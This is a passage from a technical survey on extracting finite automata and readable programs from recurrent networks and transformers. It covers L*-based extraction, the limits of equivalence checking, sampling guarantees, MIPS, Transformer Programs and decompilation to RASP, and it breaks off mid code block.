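They then generated random languages whose smallest automata have ten states over a three-letter alphabet. With a 30-second limit, the automata extracted from nine GRU networks had 10 or 11 states in eight cases and 155 in the ninth. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. In a wider set of 54 networks, including long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another common design, the method accepted an automaton for exactly the training language in 36 cases. Once it accepted a two-state automaton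 for a language that needs five states. The reported averages imply that this automaton agreed with its network on only about 80% of test strings.

Older methods did far worse on the same networks. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each dimension of the state space into equal intervals and demonstrated this on networks with eight hidden values. Halving each dimension gives 256 regions for such a network, but $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for the smallest network that Weiss and colleagues tested. After 1,000 seconds, this method hadn't produced a complete automaton, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

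A harder test used strings of letters and balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks with a 400-second limit, searching for counterexamples with either their own checker or random sampling.

| Network | Checker | Agreement on the training strings | Deepest nesting the automaton handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | regions | 99.98% | 8 |
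| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Each proposed automaton handled brackets nested up to some depth, and each counterexample typically extended that depth by one level. Random sampling rarely finds such counterexamples. With 28 possible characters, six random ones spell "((()))" about once in 480 million tries. Clustering the state vectors in advance, with up to 100 clusters, produced automata that were roughly right to depth three but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

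One of the last counterexamples for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the extraction found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

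A counterexample can reveal a mistake in either the network or the proposed automaton. The automaton was wrong about the string "0ch.nom", for example, which the network correctly rejected. To tell which one is wrong, someone has to know what the network was supposed to learn.

### Automata that grow too large

The email network also shows how extraction can fail when a network hasn't learned a simple rule. After three minutes the learner proposed an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings. The method then ran out of time while looking for the next one. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. L* makes the problem worse because it treats every output as exact, so if a network behaves erratically on a few strings, the learner adds states to reproduce each irregularity.

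Another LSTM was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds the learner proposed the automaton for exactly this language. The checker took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepted "aca11", whose only digits are 1s. With a one-minute limit, the user would have received the automaton for the intended rule and no sign that the network deviated from it. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states and matched the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings, but it was much harder to read than the first one.

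Some networks can count, and a small automaton can imitate this only up to a limited count. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, review results showing that, with limited numerical precision, GRUs are no more powerful than finite automata, while LSTMs can simulate machines with counters. On a real computer, even a counter has a limited range, so some finite automaton always matches the network exactly. That automaton may be too large to be useful, since a network state made of 50 numbers with 32 bits each can take $2^{1600}$ values.

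### Why there is no general exact checker

No algorithm can always decide whether an idealised network with unlimited precision is equivalent to an automaton. A single unit in such a network can store a whole binary string as one fraction, so 101 becomes $1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64$. With a few such units, a recurrent ReLU network can simulate any computer program.

No algorithm can always tell whether a recurrent network accepts the same strings as a given finite automaton. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program $M$, there is a network that reads strings of the letter "a" and simulates more of $M$ with each letter. One of its units stays at 0 while $M$ is running and switches to 1 when $M$ stops, and the network accepts a string if that unit is still 0 at the end. If $M$ never stops, the network accepts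 every string, as does an automaton whose only state is accepting. Otherwise the network rejects some string, so checking whether it is equivalent to this automaton would determine whether $M$ stops.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) uses an argument of this kind to show that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera extend this result to the equivalence of a network and a probabilistic automaton. Both results concern networks that assign probabilities to strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can compare a DFA with the set of strings whose probability exceeds a cut-off.

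Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem decidable but not easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking equivalence up to length $m$ takes exponential time in the worst case. This bound is less severe than it sounds because they measure time against the number of digits in $m$. A limit of a million has only seven digits, but the network may have to run for a million steps. They also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether a network's probabilities ever differ from an automaton's by more than a given amount, even for networks that store their numbers in two bits. But the network in that proof has no memory, and all the difficulty comes from a probabilistic automaton that encodes a logic puzzle. We can therefore infer little from this result about how hard it is to compare a real network with a small DFA.

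Exact checks are possible for short strings. A recurrent network that reads 20 symbols is equivalent to a feed-forward network made of 20 copies of its layer, so verifiers for feed-forward networks can search for counterexamples. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe two methods that turn the problem into one about feed-forward networks. One calculates inductive invariants, which keeps the network from growing with the length of the string. Both are limited to a fixed number of steps, whereas an automaton is appealing because it covers strings of every length.

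### Guarantees from sampling

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, extract automata that are probably approximately correct. Their checker draws random strings, using the growing sample sizes from Angluin's work, so it needs no access to the network's states. They also cap the number of states in the automaton, because L* may otherwise run forever.

If the algorithm hits the cap, the last sample contains some disagreements. Mayr and colleagues worked out what the user can still conclude. If the $i$-th sample has $\mu_i$ strings, $k$ of them are disagreements and the target error rate was $\varepsilon$, then with the chosen confidence the true error rate is at most the largest value, over all rounds $i$, of

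$$\frac{1}{\mu_i - k}\left(\mu_i\,\varepsilon + \ln\binom{\mu_i}{k}\right).$$

With no disagreements this is $\varepsilon$, but it rises quickly as disagreements increase. On a network trained on two kinds of bracket, Mayr and colleagues asked for an error rate of at most 0.005%, but the upper bound they could guarantee averaged 16%.

The guarantee also depends on how the checker draws its strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues add random letters one at a time and stop with probability $p$ at each step, so the average length is $1/p - 1$. With $p = 0.1$, only about one string in 38,000 reaches 100 letters. An automaton could be wrong on every string of 100 or more letters and still have an error rate of about 0.003%.

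### Looking for mistakes during extraction

Users often want to know whether a network ever breaks a particular rule. Extracting a complete automaton first is a slow way to find out, and it can be misleading. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sequences of actions from a cruise controller, with the rule that the driver can brake only after accelerating. Several automata extracted from the network broke the rule, but the network rejected every offending sequence they tried. They then drew two million more samples for each of those automata and found no genuine violation by the network.

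Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore check each automaton that L* proposes against the rule, which is also written as an automaton. If the proposed automaton accepts a string that the rule forbids, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, they have found a real mistake in the network and stop. If the network rejects it, L* has a new counterexample. When a proposed automaton obeys the rule, they sample strings at random to test whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects.

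This method was compared with two simpler ones, using 30 networks trained on random languages and 138 rules. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

| Method | Rules for which it found a mistake | Average time | Average length of the mistake | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
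| Checking during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling found the most mistakes, but a forbidden string of 111 letters gives little idea of what went wrong. An automaton can also help reveal a pattern behind a single mistake. In one case the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the extracted automaton. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such patterns for 81 of the 109 mistakes.

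These automata are useful for finding faults but can be poor explanations. In a second experiment, networks had to recognise possible chains of contact between people during an epidemic. The method found a mistake in each of the seven networks, usually in about a second or less. At that point, the proposed automata had only two states on average, too few to describe who met whom in a hospital or a school.

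Mayr and colleagues apply L* to the set of strings that the network accepts and a given rule forbids, which gives an automaton for the network's mistakes rather than for all its behaviour. If this automaton accepts no strings, the network probably obeys the rule, with the usual sampling guarantee, but if it accepts any, the network certainly breaks the rule. They tested this on a model of an online shop whose training data deliberately included faulty sequences. The automaton showed that the network allowed a purchase with an empty cart after a user had opened a session and listed the products. The method also successfully checked a rule on a network that classifies DNA sequences, for which extracting a full automaton had taken too long.

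The same approach can compare two networks by learning an automaton for the strings on which they differ. Mayr and colleagues tried it on two networks that had passed a test against the same Tomita grammar. The networks were not equivalent; for example, only one accepted the empty string.

### Networks that output numbers

A DFA only accepts or rejects, but many recurrent networks output a probability or a score. A weighted automaton can imitate these. It keeps a vector of $n$ numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads, so its output on a string $x_1 \dots x_k$ is

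$$\alpha^\top A_{x_1} A_{x_2} \cdots A_{x_k}\, \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the starting vector and $\beta$ turns the final vector into a single number. With one state, $\alpha = 1$ and $A_a = \beta = 1/2$, for example, a string of $n$ a's gets the probability $1/2^{n+1}$.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) presents a version of L* for weighted automata. Its checker fits a regression to the network's state vectors and uses it to decide which strings are most likely to be counterexamples. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the method has no theoretical guarantee. Weighted automata can count, because their vectors can take infinitely many values, but the reader has to interpret matrices instead of a diagram with a few arrows.

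Wu (2020), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, keeps the DFA and uses the network's scores to decide which errors matter. Let $Q(x)$ be a score between $-1$ and $1$ whose sign gives the network's verdict on $x$ and whose size gives its confidence. The error of an automaton $A$ is then the total confidence on the strings where the two disagree:

$$d(Q,A) = \sum_x |Q(x)| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{sign of } Q(x) \neq A(x)\}.$$

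The goal is to find the smallest automaton whose error is at most some limit $\eta$. The learner can therefore ignore a few strings that the network classifies with low confidence, whereas L* would add states for them.

This flexibility makes the search harder. Wu describes a fast algorithm that makes only membership queries, but its error can exceed $\eta$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the number of states. An SMT or integer-programming solver keeps the error within $\eta$ but may take exponential time. The solver needs a finite list of strings, though a short list can be enough. If the total weight of the strings of each length halves with each extra symbol, the 127 binary strings of up to six symbols carry more than 99% of the weight. Like the MaxSAT method for decision diagrams, this approach uses the solver as the learner, with no checker looking for new counterexamples.

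L* also needs a finite alphabet, because it tries every symbol in every state, but a network that reads sensor measurements has infinitely many possible symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts lattice automata, which can handle these. The method is passive, so it learns from a fixed set of examples instead of querying for counterexamples.

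### Automata from transformers and agents

A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol, so it isn't obvious which vectors the checker should divide into regions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) first approximates the transformer with a recurrent model and then extracts a DFA from that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton reflects the intermediate model's states, not the transformer's. They apply Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer, using its activations just before the output layer as the state. They also extend the method to Moore machines, which are DFAs with any number of output labels instead of just accept and reject.

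The extraction was tested on one-layer transformers, with three trained on each of seven small languages. For five languages, it recovered the correct automaton from all three transformers, usually in a fraction of a second. For a sixth, it failed once, on a transformer that hadn't learned the language well.

The seventh was parity, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s is odd. The transformers handled only short strings and did no better than chance near the end of strings of 100 symbols. Even so, in two of the three runs the extraction returned the correct two-state parity machine. Near the end of the long strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The checker explores short strings first and had stopped before reaching lengths where the transformers fail. The extracted machine therefore described the task accurately but the network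 poorly. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method is faithful when the transformer has learned the language, but users can't rely on that unless they know it has.

In another experiment, extraction revealed a fault. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the target language, and some never learned to reject strings outside it. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the correct machine needs a second state for strings that have already included a 0. The training data contained no such strings, and the machines extracted from these transformers lacked that state. At the end of long test strings, the transformers' answers were all wrong, and the extracted machines gave the same answers.

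*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines for agents based on language models. It builds them in milliseconds from records of agents' steps, and uses them to predict the next step, predict failures and stop failing runs early. These machines summarise recorded behaviour, and no checker queries the underlying model on sequences outside the records. They are also built only from positive examples, so a step missing from the machine may be one that the agent would never take or one that it hasn't taken yet.

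## Can code be read out of a network's internal states?

The learners in the previous section queried a recurrent network with strings, and some used its state vectors to look for counterexamples. Another approach starts from the vectors. If a network computes with bits or whole numbers, its states should form a regular pattern, and anyone who works out which vector stands for which number can write the rule that turns each state into the next. The resulting code has variables and arithmetic, so it can be much shorter than an automaton. For example, a running total takes one line of code, but an automaton needs a separate state for every possible total.

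### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this approach for recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*, using a method called MIPS. In each network, one feed-forward part updates the state and another computes the output from that state.

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task. MIPS varies the size of the state and the width and depth of both parts, and trains five networks at each size it tries. A size is large enough if at least one of the five gets every answer in a test batch right.
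2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler form that computes almost exactly the same outputs.
3. Run the network on many inputs, collect its states, and match each state to a set of bits or integers.
4. Tabulate how these bits or integers change at each step, and search for short formulas that reproduce the table. This search is known as symbolic regression.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

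The second step works because many different sets of weights give the same outputs. Suppose the new state is $Wh + Vx + b$, where $h$ is the old state and $x$ the next input. We can multiply every state by an invertible matrix $A$ if we also replace the weights with $AWA^{-1}$, $AV$ and $Ab$ and let the output part undo the change. Training produces one of these sets more or less at random. MIPS picks an $A$ that makes each state variable depend on as few of the others as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, this step replaces code containing lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` with code that passes each number along a row of five variables and adds them up.

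In a simple example of the third step, a network's state is a single number that is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them evenly is 1.5. The values are therefore $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$. The value for $k = 3$ never occurred, but the formula shows that it would be 4.7.

The numbering is partly arbitrary, since $k = 0, 1, 3, 4$ with an offset of 1.7 fits equally well, as does counting downwards. This probably explains why the extracted program for the task "output the current number" stores $99 - x$ and then outputs 99 minus the stored value.

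States with several dimensions can form a lattice, a regular grid that may be slanted and stretched. For these, MIPS compares the volumes of cells instead of the lengths of gaps. Real states are noisy, so MIPS allows small remainders and chooses the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data. Michaud and colleagues call this method an integer autoencoder because it compresses each state into integers and can approximately rebuild the state from them.

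Bits need a different method, because the clusters of states that represent them don't always form a grid. MIPS tries every way of assigning $2^b$ clusters to the strings of $b$ bits and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for four.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, so MIPS searched for two bits. One was the output digit and the other was the carry. Both depend only on the number of 1s among the two incoming digits and the previous carry.

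| Number of 1s | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The extracted formulas are "exclusive or" for the output digit and "more than one 1" for the carry. Together they are the addition method taught in school, which the network learned from examples alone.

### What MIPS recovered

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with sequences of 10 or 20 items. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. That comparison dates from January 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts based on short lists of examples, while the recurrent networks trained on millions of examples. The figure of 32 is a better measure of extraction, because the benchmark includes only tasks that a recurrent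 network had learned perfectly. MIPS therefore turned about half of these networks into correct code.

Some failures occurred because the states were close to a lattice but too noisy, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted it. Other networks didn't compute with discrete values. For example, they found the most frequent number in a list using continuous quantities that MIPS cannot represent.

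The smallest network isn't always the simplest. The network for the parity of the last two bits (whether their sum is odd) stored its memory in a single number but needed a layer of 229 units. The network for the parity of the last three bits used two numbers and a layer of only five units.

Rounding can also hide a flaw in the network. Suppose a network keeps a running total by multiplying its state by 0.9999 at each step and adding the next number, and we round its output to the nearest integer. It gives the right total for any ten integers from 0 to 99, but for eleven 99s it gives 1,088 instead of 1,089. MIPS would round the weight to 1 and return a formula that adds correctly at any length. A checker that tried longer sequences would find where the formula and the network differ.

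MIPS has no such checker. It tests whether the program solves the task, but doesn't search for inputs on which the program and network differ. Michaud and colleagues translated one program, the binary adder, by hand into Dafny, a language with built-in tools for proving properties of programs, and proved that it adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which would have been easy to check too, because there are only $2^{20}$ such pairs, or about a million.

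### Transformers built to be translated

Transformers are harder to read in this way because they often store several features in overlapping directions of the residual stream, so no single number in the vector corresponds to one quantity. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoided the problem by restricting the architecture.

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is a list of named variables, most with a small set of possible values. Each component writes its result to a new variable instead of adding it to a shared vector. An attention head compares two variables using a table of matching values, then either copies a value from the closest matching position or counts the matches. The MLP layers are lookup tables. Every component therefore translates directly into a few lines of Python.

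One of these networks learned to complete strings such as "a1b2b2a" with the number that followed the final letter earlier in the string, here 1. It uses two attention heads. The first copies the preceding token into a new variable at each position, so the position of the 1 also stores "a". The second attends to a position whose stored letter matches the final "a" and copies the number there.

Gradient descent can't optimize discrete choices directly, so training starts with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually lowers a temperature parameter until each mixture contains only one option. The discrete network computes the same function as its Python code by construction, so this method doesn't need a checker to compare them.

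The programs scored above 99% on five of seven small algorithmic tasks, but only 76% on listing the symbols in a string by frequency. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they fell behind ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because people can solve many of the tasks perfectly by writing programs in the same form. On a more realistic task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a Transformer Program did slightly better than an ordinary transformer.

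*Weights to Code*, by Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), presents the Discrete Transformer, which also keeps its variables separate but lets them hold any real number. As the temperature falls, each attention head becomes a pointer that copies one number from one position. Small networks with two inputs do the arithmetic, and the output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

The method derives code for this network by observing each part. It tests whether each attention head always looks back a fixed number of positions or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For arithmetic units, it records inputs and outputs and fits formulas to them with PySR, a symbolic regression tool that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula.

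For the parity of the last two bits, with $x$ the current bit and $p$ the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

$$-0.56\,\big(3.57\,(p-0.41)(x-0.41) - 0.61\big) + 0.17x + 0.17p.$$

This multiplies out to about $0.99x + 0.99p - 2.00xp + 0.01$, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to $x + p - 2xp$. That formula equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is correct on all four possible inputs, but it may not describe the arithmetic unit on other inputs. If the unit is made of ReLUs, its output is piecewise linear, whereas the formula contains the product $xp$, so the two can't be equal throughout any region of real-valued inputs.

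The Discrete Transformer's extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. The choice of tasks makes both scores look good, because it includes only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS had failed, and the Discrete Transformer failed those too. Its fourth failure was binary addition, where it scored 99%. The failures seem to come more from training than from extraction. On binary division by 3, for example, the program's root-mean-square error was 0.469, the same as the network's own error in training. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't represent.

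Some programs are less general than they look. The code for a running total adds the current number to the one nine positions earlier. This works because the network reads ten inputs followed by the totals so far, so the next input to add is always nine positions before the latest total. With twelve inputs it would be eleven positions before, and the same code would add the wrong number.

A Transformer Program is an exact translation, though it can be long. The Discrete Transformer produces short formulas, but they are only fitted to observations. For instance, a head can pass the test for "looks back one position" if it does so in most cases, and the method doesn't search for the exceptions. A checker would therefore be more useful for the Discrete Transformer than for Transformer Programs, and each unit would be relatively easy to check because it has two inputs.

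### What a checker finds

Even an exact translation into code does not establish that the network learned the task. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) used the SMT solver Z3 to search for inputs on which a Transformer Program gives a wrong answer. Their counterexamples are therefore violations of the task's specification, not disagreements between program and network. They ran the Python code on each one to confirm the error. The table shows some of the failures.

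| Task | Correct tokens in tests | Fully correct answers in tests | Failing input | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (count each symbol) | 100% | 100% | seven 4s | 6 at every position |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | six 3s | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 3, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Addition | 94.09% | 76.30% | 19 + 22 | 31 |

The code made the histogram error easy to explain. The program counted seven 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had 7 as its answer. A similar network was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, and a test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

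Lee and colleagues then added training examples with high counts and retrained five networks, all of which answered every possible input correctly. This is like a CEGIS loop with the training run as the learner, except that people choose the new examples and the next network need not fit them. On sorting, the same approach raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48. About 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of examples produced only one network without errors.

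Some programs were hard to understand even though their parts were readable. The program for listing symbols by frequency has 2,145 lines and 96 learned components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. One component correctly counted four 4s, but in the final scoring step this count lowered the score of 3, the correct second symbol, far more than the score of 4. The researchers could explain individual errors like this one, but not the program's method as a whole.

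The exact translation also applies only once training has made every choice discrete. Partway through training, when one addition network still used mixtures, it gave fully correct answers 90.5% of the time, but the code extracted from it was right only 14.2% of the time.

The solver was slow even on these small programs. It took about 100 minutes to check one of them on sequences of six symbols, though there are only 46,656. It hadn't finished checking sequences of seven symbols after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 of them instead and found no errors.

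### Formulas read from weights

Weights can sometimes reveal a formula without analysis of the network's states. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, trained small networks to recognise pairs of integers that satisfy a hidden condition, such as "$4x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 9 < 0$". Each unit in the first layer applies a sigmoid, a function that switches smoothly from 0 to 1, so the unit mostly records which side of a line the input is on. In one unit, the two weights and the constant were 4.04, 6.06 and 18.18, which are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 9 and so give the expression $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 9$. Other units had weights close to the ratio 4 : 1 : 0, which gives the other half of the condition.

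The method reads only these inequalities from the network. A conventional algorithm then combines them with "and" and "or" to fit the training examples, ignoring the later layers. The formula can therefore be right even when the network works differently. For conditions of the form "($A$ and $B$) or ($C$ and $D$)", the method always found a formula that fitted every example when the network had one hidden layer of 32 units. But Kobayashi and colleagues inspected these networks and found that they weren't computing those formulas. The networks separated the examples with many inequalities, which happened to include the right ones but mostly seemed irrelevant.

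This doesn't matter for the intended use, verifying ordinary software. A verifier often needs an invariant, a statement such as $r = m + 2n$ that stays true throughout a loop. The network supplies inequalities, another tool combines them into a candidate invariant, and an SMT solver accepts it or returns a counterexample. The method solved nine of 11 problems that the verifier couldn't solve alone, and solved the other two with extra options. But the counterexamples concern the software, and no step checks whether the invariant describes the network.

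### Do readable networks say anything about ordinary ones?

A network built to be readable may work differently from an ordinary one trained on the same task, and experiments with the Discrete Transformer support this concern. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used its arithmetic units to compute $p + \text{ReLU}(x - p)$. When Zhang and colleagues removed those units, it instead learned an attention head that points to the larger number. Both versions give the same answers, so the code recovered from one restricted network doesn't show which method an unrestricted network would use.

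Friedman and colleagues want to train models that people can read from the start, and they don't claim to explain ordinary transformers. This answers the objection only if readable models can replace ordinary ones. So far, the readable models perform worse on harder tasks and can run to thousands of lines.

Zhang and colleagues more modestly offer the Discrete Transformer as a controlled testbed for extraction methods, and say that it deliberately gives up some expressive power. That is a reasonable use, but success there may not carry over to ordinary transformers, which don't provide the separate variables, attention to one position at a time and two-input units that the researchers' tools rely on.

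MIPS is closer to ordinary practice, because its networks don't use a special architecture for readability. But it picks the smallest network that works, and larger ones have room for duplicate parts. For example, when the Discrete Transformer had more layers and heads than it needed, its program for adding two numbers grew to 78 lines. A penalty on the output weights during training cut that to 22, but someone explaining an already trained network can't use that remedy.

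## Can an ordinary transformer be decompiled into a short program?

Friedman and colleagues could translate their transformers into code because they had trained them in a special, readable form. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from transformers trained in the ordinary way. They rewrite each transformer's weights as a program that computes the same outputs. This program can be millions of lines long, so they delete as much of it as they can.

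### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. Element-wise operations change each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Attention is represented by two operations, `select`, which marks the positions each position should read, and `aggregate`, which averages the values found there.

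For example, a short program can compute what share of the tokens so far are x's. On the input "xacx", an element-wise step turns each x into 1 and every other token into 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, a `select` then picks out that position and all earlier ones, and an `aggregate` averages their values, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, builds an MLP block or an attention head for each operation, and arranges these in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. For a program like the one above, the compiled transformer needs one working attention head, one working MLP layer and a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, and the other two record whether the token is an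 x and the share of x's so far. Since researchers know which program a compiled transformer runs, they can use it to test whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

Decompilation is the inverse problem, and it is harder because training doesn't keep variables apart as Tracr does. Still, there was a reason to expect short programs in some trained networks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer will show length generalisation on it, which means handling longer inputs than those seen in training. But a network that could run a program may have learned something else. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when Weiss and colleagues compared trained transformers' attention with their RASP programs, the patterns matched only partially for reversing a string.

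### Rewriting the weights exactly

Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which follows a transformer's arithmetic more closely. A program starts with two variables and builds on them with four operations. At position $i$, `token` is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token there and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position number in the same way.

- `select` scores how strongly position $i$ attends to position $s$. It takes two variables $q$ and $k$ and a matrix $A$, and computes $\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\, k(s)$. A simpler version ignores $q$ and computes $b\,k(s)$, where $b$ is a row of numbers.
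- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax and averages a variable $u$ over the positions so far:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \leq i} w_{i,s}\, u(s), \qquad w_{i,s} = \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s' \leq i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}.$$

- An element-wise operation applies a function $f$ to one or more variables at each position, so $v(i) = f(u_1(i), u_2(i), \dots)$.
- `project` computes $B\,v(i)$, which gives every possible next token a score. The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines and usually applies softmax to get probabilities.

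To translate a transformer, write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for the values of `token` and `pos` at position $i$. The residual stream starts as $E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ contain the vectors that the network has learned for tokens and positions. An attention head with weight matrices $Q$ and $K$ scores a pair of positions as

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\, (E t_s + P p_s).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which is one `select`. The first is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s$. The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per token, so the entry in row "b" and column "o" is the score for a "b" attending to an earlier "o". A person can read this table, whereas single entries of $Q$ and $K$ usually mean nothing on their own. The table's size also doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream.

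The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions. Later layers treat these averages as new variables and multiply everything out again.

Layer normalisation makes decompilation difficult because the standard deviation it divides by depends on all the variables at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation with almost no effect on the network's outputs. The rest of the operation is linear, so they can absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. Under this assumption, they prove that any transformer built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a D-RASP program that gives the same output on every input.

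The program grows exponentially with the network's depth. Each head makes an averaged copy of every variable, so four heads turn 2 variables into 10. The method also tries to split each MLP layer into separate operations with one input each, which doubles the number to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Every head also needs a `select` for each pair of variables, so the fourth layer, where each of the four heads reads 2,000 variables, needs 16 million. With four heads per layer, the full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

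### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the 16 million lines by pruning in three stages, starting with coarse pieces that each stand for many lines.

1. Remove connections between components, such as the one from a first-layer head to a second-layer MLP.
2. Divide the surviving connections into paths that start at the input, and remove the paths that aren't needed. Each path corresponds to a variable.
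3. Multiply out the surviving attention scores and remove individual `select` lines.

A trainable gate decides what to remove. Suppose a component sends the vector $A(x)$ along a connection when the network reads the input $x$. With the gate at $g$, the receiving component gets

$$g\,A(x) + (1-g)\,a^*,$$

where $a^*$ is a constant vector, the same for every input and position. The connection is intact when $g = 1$ and ablated when $g = 0$. Each gate has a probability $\theta$ of staying open. While $\theta$ is undecided, training often uses values of $g$ between 0 and 1, to measure how the output changes as the gate opens. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities and the constants to minimise

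$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \sum \theta.$$

The first term measures how much the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's, and the sum is the expected number of surviving connections. In the third stage, a closed gate sets a score to zero. Training also finds the constants that replace the standard deviations.

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs.

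The method then tries to replace learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, called primitives. One primitive matrix makes each token attend to matching tokens, and another makes each position attend to the one before it. A primitive function sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. For matrices, the method accepts a primitive if the match stays above 95% of its post-pruning value. If no primitive fits, the method pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the resulting table.

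Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the element-wise operations in the published programs. A program of a few lines can therefore contain many learned numbers. The sorting program has five lines, but its single `select` compares numbers up to about 150 using a table with more than 20,000 entries.

### Two extracted programs

One network learned to output the most frequent letter in a string. With its variables renamed and its notation simplified, the extracted program is:

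```
shares = aggregate(token)
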